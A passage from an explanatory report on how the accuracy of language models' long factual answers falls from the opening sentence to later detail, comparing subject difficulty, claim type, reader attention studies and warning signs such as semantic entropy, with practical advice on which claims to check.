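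| Llama 3.1 8B, WildHallucinations | 45.4% → 87% | 76% | 48% |

The GPT-4o row compares the first sentence with everything after it, and the other rows compare the two ends of Chakrabarti's fitted curves.

For the sceptical explanation to account for all of GPT-4o's six-point fall, BAFE would have to reject 6.5% of the true claims after the first sentence. That is possible, since it disagreed with people on 10.7% of claims overall. But about two-thirds of its rejections after the first sentence would then have to be wrong, and when Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims, only three turned out to be true. This comparison is rough, because they studied a different model and people had done the original checking. It suggests that missing evidence explains some of the fall but probably not all of it.

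The steeper declines are much harder to attribute to measurement. To produce the decline in Qwen3-32B's LongFact++ answers by itself, a verifier would have to reject 19% of the true claims at the end of those answers, which is more than SAFE's entire rate of disagreement with people. Chakrabarti's unchecked Claude verifier may have inflated this decline. But to produce the other steep declines by itself, it would have to reject more than a third of the true claims at the end of Qwen3-32B's biographies and about three-quarters of those at the end of Llama's WildHallucinations answers.

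## Whether readers should trust the opening more than the added detail

Someone reading a long answer usually has no fact-checking program to help them, only the text. They could follow one of three rules:

- Trust the opening more than the detail that follows.
- Ignore position, and judge by how well known the subject is and what kind of claim the answer makes.
- Trust neither part without checking it.

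### What a more accurate opening is worth

GPT-4o's biographies give the clearest support for trusting the opening. Zhao and colleagues found that about 97% of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with about 91% of the claims after it. A gap of six points sounds small, but people read whole sentences. If a sentence contains four claims, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

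$$0.97^4 \approx 89\% \text{ in the opening}, \qquad 0.91^4 \approx 69\% \text{ later on}$$

About one opening sentence in nine would therefore contain a mistake, compared with nearly one later sentence in three. Errors in these biographies cluster slightly. With a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims, the share of later sentences without a mistake rises to about 71%, and the share of opening sentences without one stays at 89%.

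For GPT-4o, this advantage hardly extends beyond the first sentence, because precision already falls to 92% in the second. A reader who trusts the whole first paragraph therefore gets little of the benefit.

Readers also can't tell from position which of the later claims are wrong. About 60 claims followed the first sentence on average, so a reader who ignored them all would avoid five or six errors but lose about 55 correct claims, which were probably the reason for asking. Most people who ask about Harrison Ford already know that he is an American actor, so the opening sentence is often the least useful even though it is the most trustworthy.

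### Why the subject can matter more than the position

Models make far more errors about little-known subjects, so the start of one answer can be less reliable than the end of another. For example, Chakrabarti reports that Qwen3-32B has a fitted error rate of 45.0% for claims at the start of its WildHallucinations answers, but about 28% for those at the end of its LongFact++ answers.

Differences in checking could explain part of this gap, because the verifier searched the web for LongFact++ but had only ten saved pages per subject for WildHallucinations. For the real starting error rate on WildHallucinations to be as low as 28%, the verifier would have to reject about 24% of the true claims, which is a high rate but possible for an unchecked verifier.

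The verifier searched the web for the biographies too, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | Error rate at the start of biographies | Error rate at the end of LongFact++ answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 28% |

For the two smallest models in the table, the opening of a biography is less reliable than the last lines of an answer on a LongFact++ topic, but for the two largest it is more reliable. A reader who uses a small model on a hard subject therefore has little reason to trust the first sentence. A claim's position in the answer is a better guide to its accuracy when the model gets the basic facts right.

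Subjects also differ within a single collection, where the verifier is the same for every answer. For Qwen3-32B on LongFact++, the difficulty term in Chakrabarti's curve has a standard deviation of 1.20 on the log-odds scale, and moving from the start of an answer to its end adds 1.14. Converting these numbers back into error rates gives:

| Answer | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier than typical | 4% | 11% |
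| Typical | 11% | 28% |
| One standard deviation harder than typical | 29% | 56% |

The opening of a hard answer is about as unreliable as the ending of a typical one, and much less reliable than the ending of an easy one. If difficulty follows a bell curve, about one answer in six is at least this hard. This is better evidence for judging reliability by subject than the comparison between collections, which depends on two kinds of check.

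A claim's position in the answer still helps predict whether it is wrong after the reader takes the subject into account. Half of the WildHallucinations subjects in Chakrabarti's test had a Wikipedia page and half did not. Errors rose over the course of the answer in both groups for all eleven models. The rise was statistically significant for ten models on the subjects with a page and for six on those without. Each group had only 24 subjects, so the small sample may explain some of the non-significant results.

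The kind of claim, as well as its position, can help readers judge how far to trust it. ChatGPT's biographies, for example, had errors in 36% of numbers but only 13% of people's names. A birth date in the first sentence may therefore be less reliable than the name of a famous colleague in the fifth.

Judging an answer by its subject can be difficult, because people often ask about things they don't know and may not be able to tell whether a judge or a chemical is obscure. A quick web search can help, since a name that appears on only two or three independent pages was probably also rare in the model's training text.

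### When an error in the opening costs more

An error in the opening can do more harm than one in the later detail. If the first sentence of a biography describes a different person with the same name, everything after it may be irrelevant. An answer to a legal or medical question may open with its conclusion, and a reader may act on that alone.

GPT-4o's error rate was about 3.2 times as high after the first sentence as in it. An opening claim is therefore less likely to be wrong, but its expected harm is still greater if the average opening error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as the average later one. Misidentifying the subject is easily that harmful, but getting a birth date wrong by a day is not.

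Some newer tests already separate serious errors from minor ones. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) scores legal answers against a list of points with different values. It calls an answer "central-wrong" if it misses one of the most valuable points, and distinguishes these answers from those that miss only lesser points.

It is harder to justify checking every claim in the later text. At two minutes per claim, four opening claims take eight minutes to check, while the 60 that follow take two hours. Most readers won't spend that long on a biography they asked for out of curiosity, so they need a way to choose which claims to check. A claim's position and subject matter can both help.

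### A famous person, an obscure person and a research report

In a biography of Harrison Ford, all three rules lead to similar results. The first sentence will almost certainly be right, and most later claims will be too. Judging by the kind of claim is more useful than judging by position, because the reader can treat the year of a small early role as risky and accept his best-known parts wherever they appear. Checking every claim would be safe but mostly a waste of time.

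When the subject is obscure, readers should doubt the whole answer, including the opening, and check whatever they intend to use, although they will have fewer sources to check against. For example, the first sentence of a biography of a little-known judge such as Nisar Ahmad Kakru may include a date of birth that few sources repeat, so the date could be a guess. In GPT-5's descriptions of the least popular rivers, only about half of the claims had support. At that rate, a sentence with four independent claims would be entirely right 6% of the time. Even if each claim in the opening had an 80% chance of being right, such a sentence would be entirely right only 41% of the time.

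The evidence from biographies is least useful for a research report that begins with a summary. Unlike the first sentence of a biography, the summary states conclusions that depend on the text below it. If a conclusion needs five independent findings, each with a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. But a cautious summary could be more accurate than the body because it leaves out the details. No study discussed here has compared the accuracy of a report's summary with that of its body.

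A reader of such a report can start with the conclusion that matters most to them, find the passage that supports it, and open the source cited there. If the summary claims more than the passage does, the reader has reason to doubt it even before opening the source. This won't catch every error, since even specialists often misjudge claims in such reports.

### How readers respond to longer answers

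Readers may find it hard to follow any rule about trust, because longer text can seem more convincing than it should. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

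For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them judge which answers were right. This was scored as the chance that a participant gave a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect.

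Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

Explanations that began by saying the model was not sure considerably lowered readers' confidence. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct a wrong answer. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39%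 of the time.

These experiments are only partly relevant to long factual answers. They tested explanations, which give reasons for one answer, whereas the later paragraphs of a biography make new claims. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and participants who judged trivia answers were told not to look them up. The result is good evidence that length can raise confidence without improving judgement, but it doesn't show how much people trust the later paragraphs of a long answer.

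A newer study, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), found that the average length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how far it persuaded participants. But tailoring the answers to each person added only 21 words, much less than the difference between Steyvers and colleagues' long and short explanations. Length also changed together with the tailoring, so the study couldn't separate their effects.

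Readers may also prefer longer answers whether or not they believe them more. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study, the preferred responses were much longer than the rejected ones. Training models on such preferences may encourage detail that readers like but can't judge.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where 59 paid online workers looked while questioning chatbots about topics of their choice. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With longer responses, they spent even more time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly.

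Individual readers varied widely around this average. Some read steadily to the end, some went back to earlier passages, and some barely read the response. Layout also affected where people looked. When two responses appeared side by side, readers of the left one focused on the end of its first line and the lines just below, not on its first words. The researchers removed workers who had looked at too little of the text or written poor summaries, so ordinary users may skip more than these workers did.

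Readers who pay the most attention to the opening could notice an error there, where it may do the most harm, but could easily miss wrong details later. Chang and colleagues measured where people looked and which responses they preferred, but not whether they noticed false claims, so neither effect has been confirmed.

### Disagreement, confidence and length as warning signs

A reader might hope for a better warning sign than position. One candidate is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

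$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of answers with meaning *m*. If ten answers all give the same birthplace, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two cities, *H* is about 0.69. High disagreement suggests that the model is guessing.

Chakrabarti calculated semantic entropy for false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It was 28% to 34% lower for the false claims that directly followed an answer's first error than for the first error itself. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were 10,900 of these follow-on errors and 2,858 first errors, so semantic entropy was a weaker warning sign for most of the false claims in the comparison.

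The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates them from true ones. Follow-on errors could still cause more disagreement than correct claims do. If the repeated answers all start from text that contains the first error, they may agree because they all build on it, which would explain the drop. A reader can avoid that problem by asking the question in a new conversation.

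Readers could also use the model's confidence in each claim as a guide. Amit and colleagues tested this on their SALT exercises, using the same kind of score as Steyvers and colleagues. Many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 at separating correct items from incorrect ones within a single output, so some did no better than guessing. Confidence worked better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for individual items.

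A model's confidence in a whole answer may not help readers find the errors in it. A model may be less confident about a hard exercise than an easy one without indicating which number in the hard one is wrong. Similarly, low confidence about an obscure person could warn readers about the whole biography without identifying the false date.

Models that reasoned before answering were more accurate, but their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores about 23% lower. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the model's words worked better than confidence the model stated when asked, but most people who use a chatbot can see only the stated kind. The results may not apply to biographies, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's statement that it is 95% sure of a date.

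Length itself can also signal an error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions, with prompts that asked for concise answers, and found that wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompts also included example answers, word count alone scored 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral at separating wrong answers from right ones. These scores were fairly close to the 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, a method that needs ten extra answers to every question.

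Part of this signal may come from refusals, which the study counted as wrong. A sentence explaining that the model can't answer is longer than a correct two-word answer. Uncertainty may also lengthen answers directly. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models sometimes add text when they are unsure.

Comparing different models by answer length can give the opposite result. In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. Length is a more useful warning when one model writes far more than a question requires.

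### What a reader can do

Asking for a short answer has been tested most directly. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100 words instead of 500, precision was four points higher in biographies and about one point higher on other subjects. The gain is modest, and the reader also gets fewer facts. Asking doesn't always work, either, since the two small models in *The Illusion of Progress* frequently ignored requests for brevity.

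An answer can be shorter without leaving out anything important. In *Legal Research Bench*, the expert answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The paper found that most of the extra length in the models' answers was headings, background and discussion of undisputed points. Short answers might also reduce the unjustified confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured, but neither they nor Zhao and colleagues tested whether shorter answers leave people better informed.

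Checking other sources had disappointing results in two recent studies. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who opened more AI sources gave more accurate answers, but opening other kinds of source made almost no difference. Participants may have opened more sources when they found a question hard, which could partly explain these results.

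In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. A study this small could easily miss a moderate change. Still, the result suggests that seeing the evidence may not be enough, and that readers need to decide in advance what they will do if a claim fails a check.

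A reader can check a detail, such as when the judge became chief justice, by asking about it in a new conversation without pasting in the earlier answer. Indirect evidence suggests that this works better for spotting doubtful claims than for correcting them. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when it saw them separately, but the models that Sadi and colleagues tested on obscure facts almost never gave the right answer when asked again.

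An invented example shows how to interpret the second answer. Suppose a model repeats 95% of its correct claims when asked afresh, but only half of its false ones:

| Chance that the original claim is wrong | Well-known subject | Little-known subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking again | 10% | 50% |
| If the second answer agrees | 6% | 34% |
| If the second answer differs | 53% | 91% |

Disagreement is a strong reason to check another source for both subjects, but agreement is reassuring only for the well-known one, because a third of the repeated claims about the little-known subject would still be false. None of the studies covered here has tested this method with people reading long answers.

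More general advice has even less evidence behind it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) recommends, among other things, checking according to context and treating a model as an assistant. The researchers based this advice on what 192 people reported about their experiences, and did not test whether following it reduces mistakes. The paper also cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy, so many people may currently do no checking.

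A reader with only a few minutes should first check whether the answer describes the right person or question, because a mistake there can make everything else useless. Dates and numbers come next. At the error rates in ChatGPT's biographies, checking 20 numbers would find about seven errors, while checking 20 people's names would find about three. Those rates come from a 2023 model, and nobody has tested this order of checks on readers. If a check finds an error, the reader should also check the next claim, because in GPT-4o's biographies a claim that followed an error was roughly twice as likely to be wrong as one that followed a correct claim.
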